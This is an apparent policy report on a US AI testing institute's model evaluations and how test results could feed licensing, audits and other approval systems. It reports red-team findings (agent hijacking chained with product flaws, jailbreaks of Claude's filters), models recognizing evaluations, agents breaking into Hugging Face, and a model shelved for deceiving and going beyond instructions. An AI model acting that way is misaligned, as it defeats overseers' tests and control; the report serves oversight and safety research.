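Suppose the hospital's coding agent reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 2 million stored ones, and writes 50,000 during a repair. The repair would cost about 38 cents with DeepSeek V4 and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. But a single question of 10,000 new tokens with a 1,000-token answer would cost about 2.1 cents with DeepSeek V4 and 1.2 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. The models may also need different numbers of tokens for the same job. The institute compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failures.

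The way the institute presents a comparison can favour one side even when it has fixed the benchmarks in advance, as it did for DeepSeek V4. One chart in CAISI's report showed the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen alongside some of the institute's own, but included only those of the institute's benchmarks on which V4 lagged. It left out the mathematics benchmarks on which V4 was about level with the American models.

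The three reports published between May and July 2026 contain no test of political content. The joint work on Kimi K3 gives some protection against national bias, since the British government has less interest in showing that American companies are ahead. On the whole, the criticism applies more to how officials have presented the results than to the measurements. The institute could help by publishing its security findings separately from comparisons of price and market share.

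### What developers changed after the tests

The clearest evidence that the testing has led to changes comes from the companies. In 2025 OpenAI published an account of security improvements that resulted from its work with the institute and UK AISI. In one case, summarized by the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its users. Under some conditions, an attacker could use them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites.

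CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But researchers combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The case shows how outside testers can help, since checking each flaw separately could have missed the danger.

Anthropic let the institute and UK AISI attack several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Burges Salmon, the testers got past them with methods including coded messages and universal jailbreaks (which work on many kinds of request). Anthropic responded by changing the filters' design and improving particular filters.

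UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both institutes work with the two companies to find and fix weaknesses. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and they have an incentive to pick ones that were fixed quickly. The institute has published no full report on either case, so outsiders can't tell how many other weaknesses it found that the companies left unfixed.

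These were improvements to products. The institute's published reports describe no release that a developer delayed or cancelled because of the institute's tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. But Z.ai announced that delay a month before the institute published its assessment.

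The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from writing exploits or attacking networks. They published their findings four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the model's parameters. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the parameters anyway.

The institute has published no report on the findings behind the export controls that halted two American models in June 2026, so it isn't publicly known whether its tests played any part.

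## What test results would have to show for an approval

No American law makes the release of a frontier model depend on its test results, and the institute can't block a release. Congress would have to create that power and decide what counts as passing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, describes approval regulation as a system in which a company may not sell, or sometimes even develop, a product until experiments have satisfied a regulator that it is safe. The institute's evaluations produce scores, transcripts and lists of successful attacks, and a regulator would need rules for deciding from these whether to approve a model.

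### The parts of an approval decision

The regulator has to define what it is approving. For the hospital, this could be the model, the agent with its tools and its blocked folder, or the agent as the night shift uses it. A developer with approval for a model with its filters on shouldn't be able to sell it with them off.

The regulator also needs a standard more specific than "safe", so that evidence can show whether the agent meets it. One example is "fewer than one repair in a million sends a result to the wrong patient". A standard can also be relative, such as requiring the agent to make no more mistakes than the hospital's technicians.

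The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. In the imaginary uplift trial described earlier, the model's uplift was somewhere between 2 and 28 percentage points, and the developer's threshold was 10. The developer couldn't release the model if it had to prove that the uplift was below 10 points, but it could if the government had to prove that the uplift was above 10. Inconclusive results are common in this field, so the burden of proof may matter as much as the threshold.

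The regulator must also say whose tests it accepts as evidence, how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the developer has to hand over unfavourable results.

An approval can carry conditions, such as having a technician check every repair or selling the model only to vetted customers. It also needs rules for when it lapses. It could lapse on a fixed date, when the developer changes the model, or when someone publishes a way past the model's safeguards.

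*Certified Safe* would start the approval process before the model exists. A developer planning to use more than a certain amount of computation would need permission to begin training. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model met them all, the regulator would issue a card listing the conditions for the model's use. The early start is partly a precaution against theft and unauthorized internal use, since both can happen before a release. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the amount of computation may be a poor way to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

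### How drugs, aircraft and electrical equipment get approval

| | Prescription drugs | Airliners | Electrical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing approved | A drug at set doses for a stated condition | A design | A product, usually from named factories |
| Standard | Benefits outweigh risks for that use | Federal airworthiness rules | A published safety standard |
| Burden of proof | On the manufacturer | On the manufacturer | On the manufacturer |
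| Main evidence | Animal studies and clinical trials | Engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests | Laboratory tests of samples |
| Typical conditions | Warnings and limits on the label | Operating limits and required maintenance | Use within rated limits, factory inspections |
| What can end or reopen approval | New evidence of harm, a new use | A safety defect, a design change | A changed product, a failed inspection |

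Drug testing provides direct evidence of whether a drug helps or harms patients. After studies of dosing and toxicity, thousands of patients take part in trials, and researchers count how many recover and how many fall ill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then takes 6 to 10 months to review the results, according to *Certified Safe*. Many frontier models would no longer be at the frontier by the time such a review ended.

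A drug also has an intended use. Doctors can prescribe it for other conditions, but it still acts on the human body. The same frontier model might repair a hospital's software for one user and help another user attack the hospital, and a trial for one of those uses would reveal little about the other.

Aircraft certification depends less on counting outcomes. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype that long, so engineers test individual parts to measure how often they fail, then use their knowledge of the design to calculate how often several would fail together. They also run tests to check their predictions. Nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts with known failure rates, so testers have to rely much more on running the whole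 model.

Even in aviation, approving changes is difficult. Regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX as a variant of an older airliner. Its new software could push the nose down because of a faulty signal from a single sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. AI developers change their products far more often than Boeing does. Repeating every test after every update would halt the updates, including those that fix security flaws, but skipping tests for small changes might let a dangerous one through. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers describe planned changes, and how they will test them, in their applications. They can then make those changes without applying again.

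The Occupational Safety and Health Administration relies on private laboratories, whose competence it has checked, to test most electrical equipment used in American workplaces. The laboratory tests a sample against a published limit, such as the maximum current that may leak through the casing. Any competent laboratory should get about the same result, and engineers know roughly how much current can stop a heart. AI evaluators lack a comparable link between a score and harm. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, but nobody can convert that into a number of successful attacks on hospitals without guessing how many attackers would use the model, how good the hospitals' defences are and how much damage each attack would do.

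A laboratory's published test also works best on products that can't recognize it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the hospital's agent makes no dangerous mistake in 300 independent trials. The first section used a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, to put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1 percent. The rule comes from asking which failure rate, p, would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

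(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 300) = 0.0099, or about 1 percent

The three in the rule is the natural logarithm of 0.05 without its minus sign, which is 2.996. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need

2.996 ÷ 0.000001 = about 3 million trials without a failure.

If testers see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials in all. At an hour each, even 3 million trials would take about 4,200 copies of the agent running continuously for 30 days. A large developer could probably afford the computing, but writing 3 million realistic tasks would be harder. Running the same 200 programs 15,000 times each would reveal little about how the agent performs on other programs.

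A standard as strict as one in a million makes sense because a regulator would be approving the agent for many hospitals at once. At that rate, a single hospital that makes a thousand repairs a month would have one such failure in about 83 years, but 300 such hospitals together would have one every three or four months.

The calculation is also valid only if the situations in the trials come up about as often as they will in real use. Testers can reasonably aim for that with accidents but not with attacks, because attackers keep trying until they find the rare request that works and then reuse it. A model could pass 3 million ordinary trials and still fail the first time someone guessed the right wording.

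A developer could also get a clean record by repeating the test enough times. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake in 1 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without one. If its developer can run the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 40 percent. Drug companies have to include all their experimental results in an application, according to *Certified Safe*, and an AI regulator would need a similar rule.

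### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

The share of flagged models that are actually safe depends on both the test's accuracy and how many of the models tested are dangerous. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, so half of the flagged models would be safe.

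| | Held back | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe models | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

So half of the models held back are safe, even though the test is right 90 percent of the time. Approval is still informative, because the share of dangerous models falls from 10 percent of those submitted to about 1.2 percent of those approved. If only 2 of the 100 models were dangerous, about 85 percent of those held back would be safe. If 30 were dangerous, about 21 percent of those held back would be safe.

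The regulator could give the 18 models a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, and release those that pass. On average this would release about eight of the nine safe models, but also 0.9 of the dangerous ones, nearly doubling the number that get through. If the regulator instead gave all 100 models both tests and held back any that failed either, only 0.1 dangerous models would get through on average, but about 17 safe ones would be held back. The better policy depends on the harm a dangerous model would do and the value of the safe models. Holding back 17 safe models might be worth it if the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands, but clearly not if it is a tendency to write clumsy code.

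Two tests of the same model probably won't have independent errors. If a model hides an ability whenever it recognizes a test, a second test that it also recognizes adds little. A regulator would also see few frontier models a year and might never learn which of those it held back were safe, so it couldn't measure its error rates nearly as well as the table implies.

### Safety cases

Regulators of some dangerous industries ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators, for example, require one for offshore oil platforms. The operator states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, which can include tests, the system's design, calculations and staff training.

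An AI developer could argue that its model is unable to do some harm, that its safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model has no tendency to cause it. Each argument needs a different kind of test, as the first section explained. The case for the hospital's agent might look like this:

- **Main claim:** fewer than one repair in a million sends a result to the wrong patient without anyone noticing.
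- **The agent:** fewer than 1 in 100 of its repairs would misdirect a result.
- **An automatic check:** it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those bad repairs.
- **A technician:** he or she overlooks fewer than 1 in 100 of the bad repairs that get past the check.

Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million. Testers could support each claim with 300 failure-free trials, or 900 in all, whereas testing the whole system would take 3 million. (For 95 percent confidence in all three claims together, they would need about 410 trials of each.) Aircraft engineers use much the same method to reach one in a billion.

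The saving depends on the technician being as likely to catch a bad repair that the check misses as any other bad repair. Suppose a supplier changes its patient numbers, so that some results go to another real patient and look normal to both the check and the technician. If this happens in one bad repair in ten, about one repair in a thousand will send a result to the wrong patient unnoticed. That is a thousand times the limit, even though each safeguard might have passed its own test.

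If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 trials, testers have no real bad repairs with which to test the check or the technician. They have to invent some, and these may be easier to spot than real ones.

A safety case also covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and they usually work for the company that wants approval. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A regulator can reduce this risk by paying independent experts to look for flaws in the safety case, but they would need to know the system almost as well as the developer does.

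Safety cases still seem more suitable than a single pass mark for frontier models, because they require a developer to explain why a score is evidence of safety. But a well-written argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A regulator should be able to reject the whole case when one essential claim lacks support.

### Monitoring after approval

Some failures will appear only in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), by Rao, Keller and colleagues at the institute, examines how organizations look for them. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. According to the paper, tests before release aren't enough because models and their users are variable, and because some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion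 that they behave differently in ordinary use.

The report divides monitoring into six categories, which the hospital could apply to its agent.

| Category | What the hospital might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Do the repairs still work after a supplier's update? |
| Operations | Is the agent available when a program breaks at night? |
| Human factors | Can technicians understand the repairs, or do they approve them unread? |
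| Security | Has anyone tried to hijack the agent? |
| Compliance | Does the agent's handling of patient records follow the law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are patients better off? |

Monitoring can supply evidence on a scale that testing can't. If 300 hospitals each make a thousand repairs a month, they will reach 3 million in ten months. If they report no failures, that record would support the one-in-a-million standard, provided that they would have noticed any failure. If they notice only half of the failures, the same record supports a weaker limit on the failure rate, two in a million. Patients would be exposed to the risk while the evidence came in. A regulator could limit this exposure by approving the agent for ten hospitals first and adding more as the record grew.

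Current practice falls short of this. Workshop participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. Rao and colleagues also found that developers may not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them, and privacy law can prevent customers from sharing their logs. AI incident databases use different criteria, and people checking an AI system's work may not be able to keep up with it. The report lists these problems but doesn't set requirements, and the institute couldn't enforce any.

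Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* reports that Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realized that one of its own tests had caused it. An approval could require developers to keep logs so they can trace such an attack to their tests sooner, and to report serious incidents by a deadline. It should also state in advance which findings would lead to suspension, because a regulator will find it harder to act once thousands of customers depend on a product. Suspension would be much less effective for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

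### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers already make decisions like these for themselves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

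Test results can therefore stop a release, even a few weeks before a planned launch. These tests measured the model's tendencies, which are harder to measure than its capabilities, but OpenAI still considered the results reliable enough to act on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company had also paused some training earlier, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements for them.

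But OpenAI chose the tests, set the bar and judged the result, and it could have released the model anyway. Improvement over a predecessor is also a weak standard by itself, because a model can improve on a bad predecessor and still be dangerous. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next models on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Under an approval system, someone outside the company would have had to agree that the new models met the standard.

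### Is the science ready?

Many people who test AI think their methods are too immature to support approvals. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) includes a warning that when every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, the developers may be training their models on it. Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a tougher hacking benchmark would need unpublished security flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A hundred of them would cost $5 million to $10 million, and testers would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. *Certified Safe* supports approval regulation but lists the lack of reliable experiments among its five main challenges and calls better evaluation methods an urgent need.

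An immature test can do harm if people trust it. A government approval might persuade a hospital to drop its own checks. The approval process could also protect large companies from competitors that can't afford it. The AI Now Institute (2024), which draws lessons for AI from the FDA, says the agency's hurdles have hindered competition and its reliance on industry fees for testing raises ethical concerns.

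Regulators in other fields didn't wait for good tests. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Its laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* points out that no law then governed the safety of such medicines. The law that followed in 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object and didn't require proof that a drug worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the weaker law, so even an imperfect approval system prevented a great deal of harm.

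This history is a good argument against waiting for perfect tests, but it doesn't show that today's AI tests are good enough. A simple toxicity test would have caught the 1937 poison, because it acted quickly on anyone who took enough of it. AI has a few tests that are nearly as clear. If a model breaks into a well-defended copy of a hospital network by itself, the regulator doesn't need a precise failure rate to demand strong safeguards before the model is released. But if a model fails at the same task, the cause may be weak elicitation, too few attempts or the model recognizing the test, rather than a lack of ability.

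Current methods can therefore support some refusals better than a general declaration that a model is safe. A regulator could start by holding back models that clearly show a dangerous capability until their safeguards pass a demanding test. It could allow the others without certifying them as safe, on condition that their developers monitor them and report incidents. Approval for a narrow use is more realistic than general approval. The hospital's agent has one job, a known setting, a blocked folder and people who can count its mistakes, so its approval could work much more like a drug's.

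## Who could grant approval and how the institute's tests would feed in

Approval requires someone with the legal authority to decide, which the institute has never had. The table shows the main ways to provide that authority. Voluntary review already exists but leaves the decision with the developer. The other options would need a new law, a new organization or new terms in government contracts.

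| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who decides | The institute's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review, as now | Executive Order 14409 and agreements with developers | The developer | Tests models and tells the developer what it found |
| Licensing by statute | A new act of Congress | A federal agency | Could write and run the agency's tests |
| Industry body under government supervision | A new act, though a voluntary version could start without one | The body, subject to a supervising agency and the courts | Could supervise the body and check its tests |
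| Certification by private evaluators | A new federal law, or state laws | The evaluator, if developers must do what it says | Could license the evaluators |
| Purchasing conditions | Existing powers over federal contracts | The agency that is buying | Could supply the tests |

In summer 2026 the government held back two companies' models without using any of the four new arrangements.

### The summer interventions

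The first case was Anthropic's, in June. Under US export law, a company may need a licence to give foreign nationals access to a controlled technology, even if they live in the United States. A company that sells access over the internet can't easily check its customers' nationality, which may be why Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. If the hospital's coding agent had run on Fable 5, then however good its repairs were, it would have stopped working for weeks.

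The models were withdrawn from every customer, reportedly because officials had found ways past their safeguards. It isn't publicly known who ran those tests, how much effort the bypasses took or how much dangerous help the models then gave, so outsiders can't judge whether the findings justified such a broad withdrawal.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide the model into restricted tiers, after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those behind the Anthropic restrictions. There is no public sign that the government used a formal legal power this time. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes the government's action as pressure from the White House. Both restrictions had ended by the end of July, through informal negotiations according to Thomas.

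The reported evidence against GPT-5.6 was about capability, while the evidence against Anthropic's models included a failure of safeguards. Limiting access to vetted customers is a sensible response to a finding about capability alone, because those customers can use the model while testers find out how well its filters work. But without a published report, other developers can't learn from either case what would have been good enough.

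### Whether voluntary review is licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress argued that these interventions had created a licensing system in practice. The executive order states that its review section does not authorize one. Both can be true, because that statement applies only to the review section and does not change export law, which the government can still use to stop a model.

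The threat of export controls also gives developers a reason to take part in the review, since most would probably rather learn of a problem before launch than have a product shut down afterwards.

Still, the arrangement is licensing only in a loose sense. A licensing system normally tells applicants what they have to prove, how long the decision will take and where they can appeal. Developers had none of this in June. The export control law of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies. A developer that completes the 30-day review also gets no permission that would protect it from later export controls. The public doesn't get the main benefit of licensing either, because the government doesn't have to examine every dangerous model.

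A better description might be an occasional veto with unpublished rules, and it isn't always clear who holds the veto. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the blogger thezvi described the Commerce Department deciding who could use the most powerful model while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge.

Under voluntary review, the government can change the tests as quickly as models change, and developers may be more open with a tester that can't punish them. The fixes to ChatGPT Agent and to the filters on Claude came from this kind of cooperation. The main weakness is that developers can ignore the findings unless officials outside the institute step in.

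### Licensing by statute

Congress could bar companies from releasing a frontier model without a federal agency's permission. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that supported more money for the institute, proposes a federal regulator. The regulator would set public standards with advice from industry, government analysts and independent researchers, and the government itself would verify that developers meet them. The government could also intervene against an imminent threat that the standards don't cover, but a court would have to review the intervention promptly. Under that rule, Anthropic could have asked a judge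 in June whether the bypasses justified such a drastic step.

ARI would also never let standards fall below a level already set. This protects the standards from lobbying, but it could cause problems while the science is young. Suppose the regulator requires every model to score below 20 percent on some hacking benchmark, and researchers then find that the score has little to do with real attacks. The regulator should be able to drop that requirement without showing that the replacement is stricter.

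The institute could support a licensing system in the same way that NIST already influences computer security. It would publish a test procedure, such as a standard attack on a well-defended copy of a hospital network, and the licensing agency would cite that procedure in a regulation. The institute could also run the test, but the agency would decide whether to grant the licence.

In theory, licensing has the strongest case because all developers would face the same published requirements, and a refusal would come with reasons that a court could examine. Lawfare reports that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

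Getting the law passed would be difficult. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the recommendations of Obernolte and Lieu's task force obsolete.

A law wouldn't keep politics out of the decisions, either. Thomas points out that since the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A developer that had quarrelled with the White House might reasonably doubt that its application would get a fair hearing.

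### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July 2026 that a different body make the decision. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Brokers have to join FINRA and pay for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve its rules.

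Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive capabilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that participation would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of offering a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Thomas proposed a similar idea in April, and Google adopted it in a June paper. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC.

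#### How it could work

Thomas gives the most detailed design. Courts don't let a private body make binding rules by itself, so a government supervisor would have to approve the industry body's rules. Thomas would also let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry body did too little. This would give companies a reason to act, since they would rather draft the rules themselves.

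The body's examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass, which would close a gap in the present 30-day review. A developer could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

Thomas would build the supervisor from the institute. The institute's work testing models before release and coordinating agencies would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. Its work on standards, foreign models and international cooperation would stay at NIST. The industry body would run most of the tests, so the institute would run its own mainly to check them.

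A small calculation shows how much checking that would take. Suppose the industry body examines ten models in a year and wrongly passes three. If the institute repeats the tests on two of the ten, chosen at random, its chance of picking at least one of the three is

1 − (7 ÷ 10 × 6 ÷ 9) = 53 percent.

With four models, the chance rises to 83 percent. Because there are so few frontier models, the institute would have to repeat a large share of the tests to be a useful check, and it would need the staff to do so.

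One of the best arguments for an industry body is that it could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas estimates that one costs about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. At that rate, the $10 million that Congress allowed for expanding the institute's work in fiscal 2026 would pay for about ten engineers.

Binding rules would need legislation, but Thomas thinks the president could start sooner. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and shield them from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Developers could then agree on testing guidelines and submit them to the institute. They would not be required to comply, so this early version would be only a little stronger than voluntary review.

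#### Whether the industry would control it

The obvious objection is that developers would be paying whoever judges them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the sellers of the investments they rated. That arrangement damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

Thomas's answer is mostly about the board. Most of its members would have no business ties to the industry, as on FINRA's board, where 12 public governors sit with 10 from industry. Only the board could remove its members, so neither a developer nor a president could dismiss them. Funding would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would spread the cost and leave no single developer with much influence over the budget.

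Nguyen and colleagues don't think board seats are enough, because public members can acquire new conflicts of interest. They would divide the work among separate organizations. Neutral sources would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", the industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to commit money and access together for several years, so they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

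The separation seems worth having even if it slows the process somewhat. Developers who fund the work of defining "safe" can influence every test result at once, while paying for computers that all testers use gives them little control over any particular result.

Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a test of an AI model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an attractive target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which findings the body will publish, which it will give only to the developer and which it will classify. The institute already works with cleared specialists, so it could handle the classified findings.

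### Certification by private evaluators

A law could instead require developers to hire private evaluators and have the government check the evaluators, as the draft bill by Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan would. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the institute would license "independent verification organizations" and that frontier developers would have to retain one for regular audits. A recently passed Illinois bill, SB 315, also calls for audits, but only of whether a company follows its own safety plan. The federal draft would have the auditor judge whether the plan is good enough to deal with catastrophic risks.

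The draft doesn't require a company to follow the auditor's advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version they introduce will require it. A private auditor could then in effect hold back a release. The institute would have power over the auditor but still none over the model.

The institute's tests could help license auditors. The institute could give each applicant the same model with a known weakness and see who finds it. It could also require auditors to use common methods, such as stating how many attempts they made and whether a score is meant to apply beyond the benchmark. Without common methods, developers could choose the auditor with the easiest test.

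Private certification could grow faster than a government laboratory, and several evaluators might catch more problems than one would. But developers would choose and pay the evaluators, which would create a more direct version of the conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have. The institute would have to be willing to revoke the licence of an evaluator that passed bad models, which would be hard if only four or five organizations were qualified.

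There may be even fewer auditors than that. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal framework, also relies on outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the proposal's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. This is a reason to license the first auditors before making anyone depend on their verdicts, rather than to give up on auditing.

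### Conditions on what the government buys

The government needs no new licensing law to refuse to buy a model that hasn't passed a test. The institute has agreed to work on evaluating AI for government purchasing with the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use. The buying agency, not the institute, would decide whether to accept a product.

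Cloud computing provides a precedent. Companies that want to store federal data generally need authorization through FedRAMP, a program run by the GSA. FedRAMP's security requirements come from a NIST publication, and private assessors check most of the products. A similar system for AI agents could use both the institute's tests and licensed evaluators.

If the hospital belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the department could require any coding agent to stay inside its folder during an attack, be tested on repairs the supplier hasn't seen, and go through new tests after every major update. Current tests can support requirements as narrow as these. If the requirements work, private hospitals might copy them.

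Purchasing conditions have a limited reach, however. A model that the department rejects would still be on sale to everyone else, including a gang that wanted to attack the hospital. A developer could also make a version with strict safeguards for the government and sell the public one with weaker safeguards.

The conditions needn't concern safety, either. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A future president could use the same power to demand something different. The institute could reduce this risk by publishing its methods, because people could then see more easily which conditions had a technical basis.

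### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September 2026, the Trump administration chose self-regulation for the time being. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, give staff enough authority to prevent unauthorized hacking, have outside evaluations, and let an independent board committee review progress. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the institute, did not sign.

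Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

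According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But its leaders warned developers that they wouldn't tolerate delays in reporting incidents, and the Pentagon official, Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system. This could give the government the early notice it lacked when agents broke into Hugging Face, although the task force's warning doesn't legally require developers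 to report incidents.

#### A possible self-regulatory body

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, predicts that Clayton will probably let the six companies create a self-regulatory organization. As a former SEC chair, Clayton has overseen one such organization, FINRA. But the new one might have much less legal backing than Hassabis wants. Nguyen expects the task force to give it voluntary guidance and then consider whether it needs support from an executive order or a law. Without that support, the companies could ignore the rules they wrote.

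Nguyen would open the body to hospitals, banks and public-interest groups, which could complain to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice. A hospital, for example, could object that a proposed agent test didn't check whether results went to the wrong patient. He also wants a national laboratory or similar research center, such as Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to help choose what to measure, so the AI Safety Institute might not have that role.

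#### What has happened since

On 3 December, the six companies agreed on their first deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

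The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish. The Force's 120 days end less than two weeks after the January deadline, so it may have to recommend a permanent system before it sees the audit findings.

The White House has been taking more control of the institute. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

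ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST did release the institute's draft on uplift trials later in November, but the institute's last published evaluation of a named model is from 17 September.

Closer control could help end the disputes between agencies, and a White House official spoke of coordination problems. But it would also make the institute less useful to an approval system. If the people who negotiate with developers also supervise the testers, outsiders will find it harder to trust a convenient result. Results that embarrass an American company are the most likely to come under pressure.

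### Should the institute decide as well as test?

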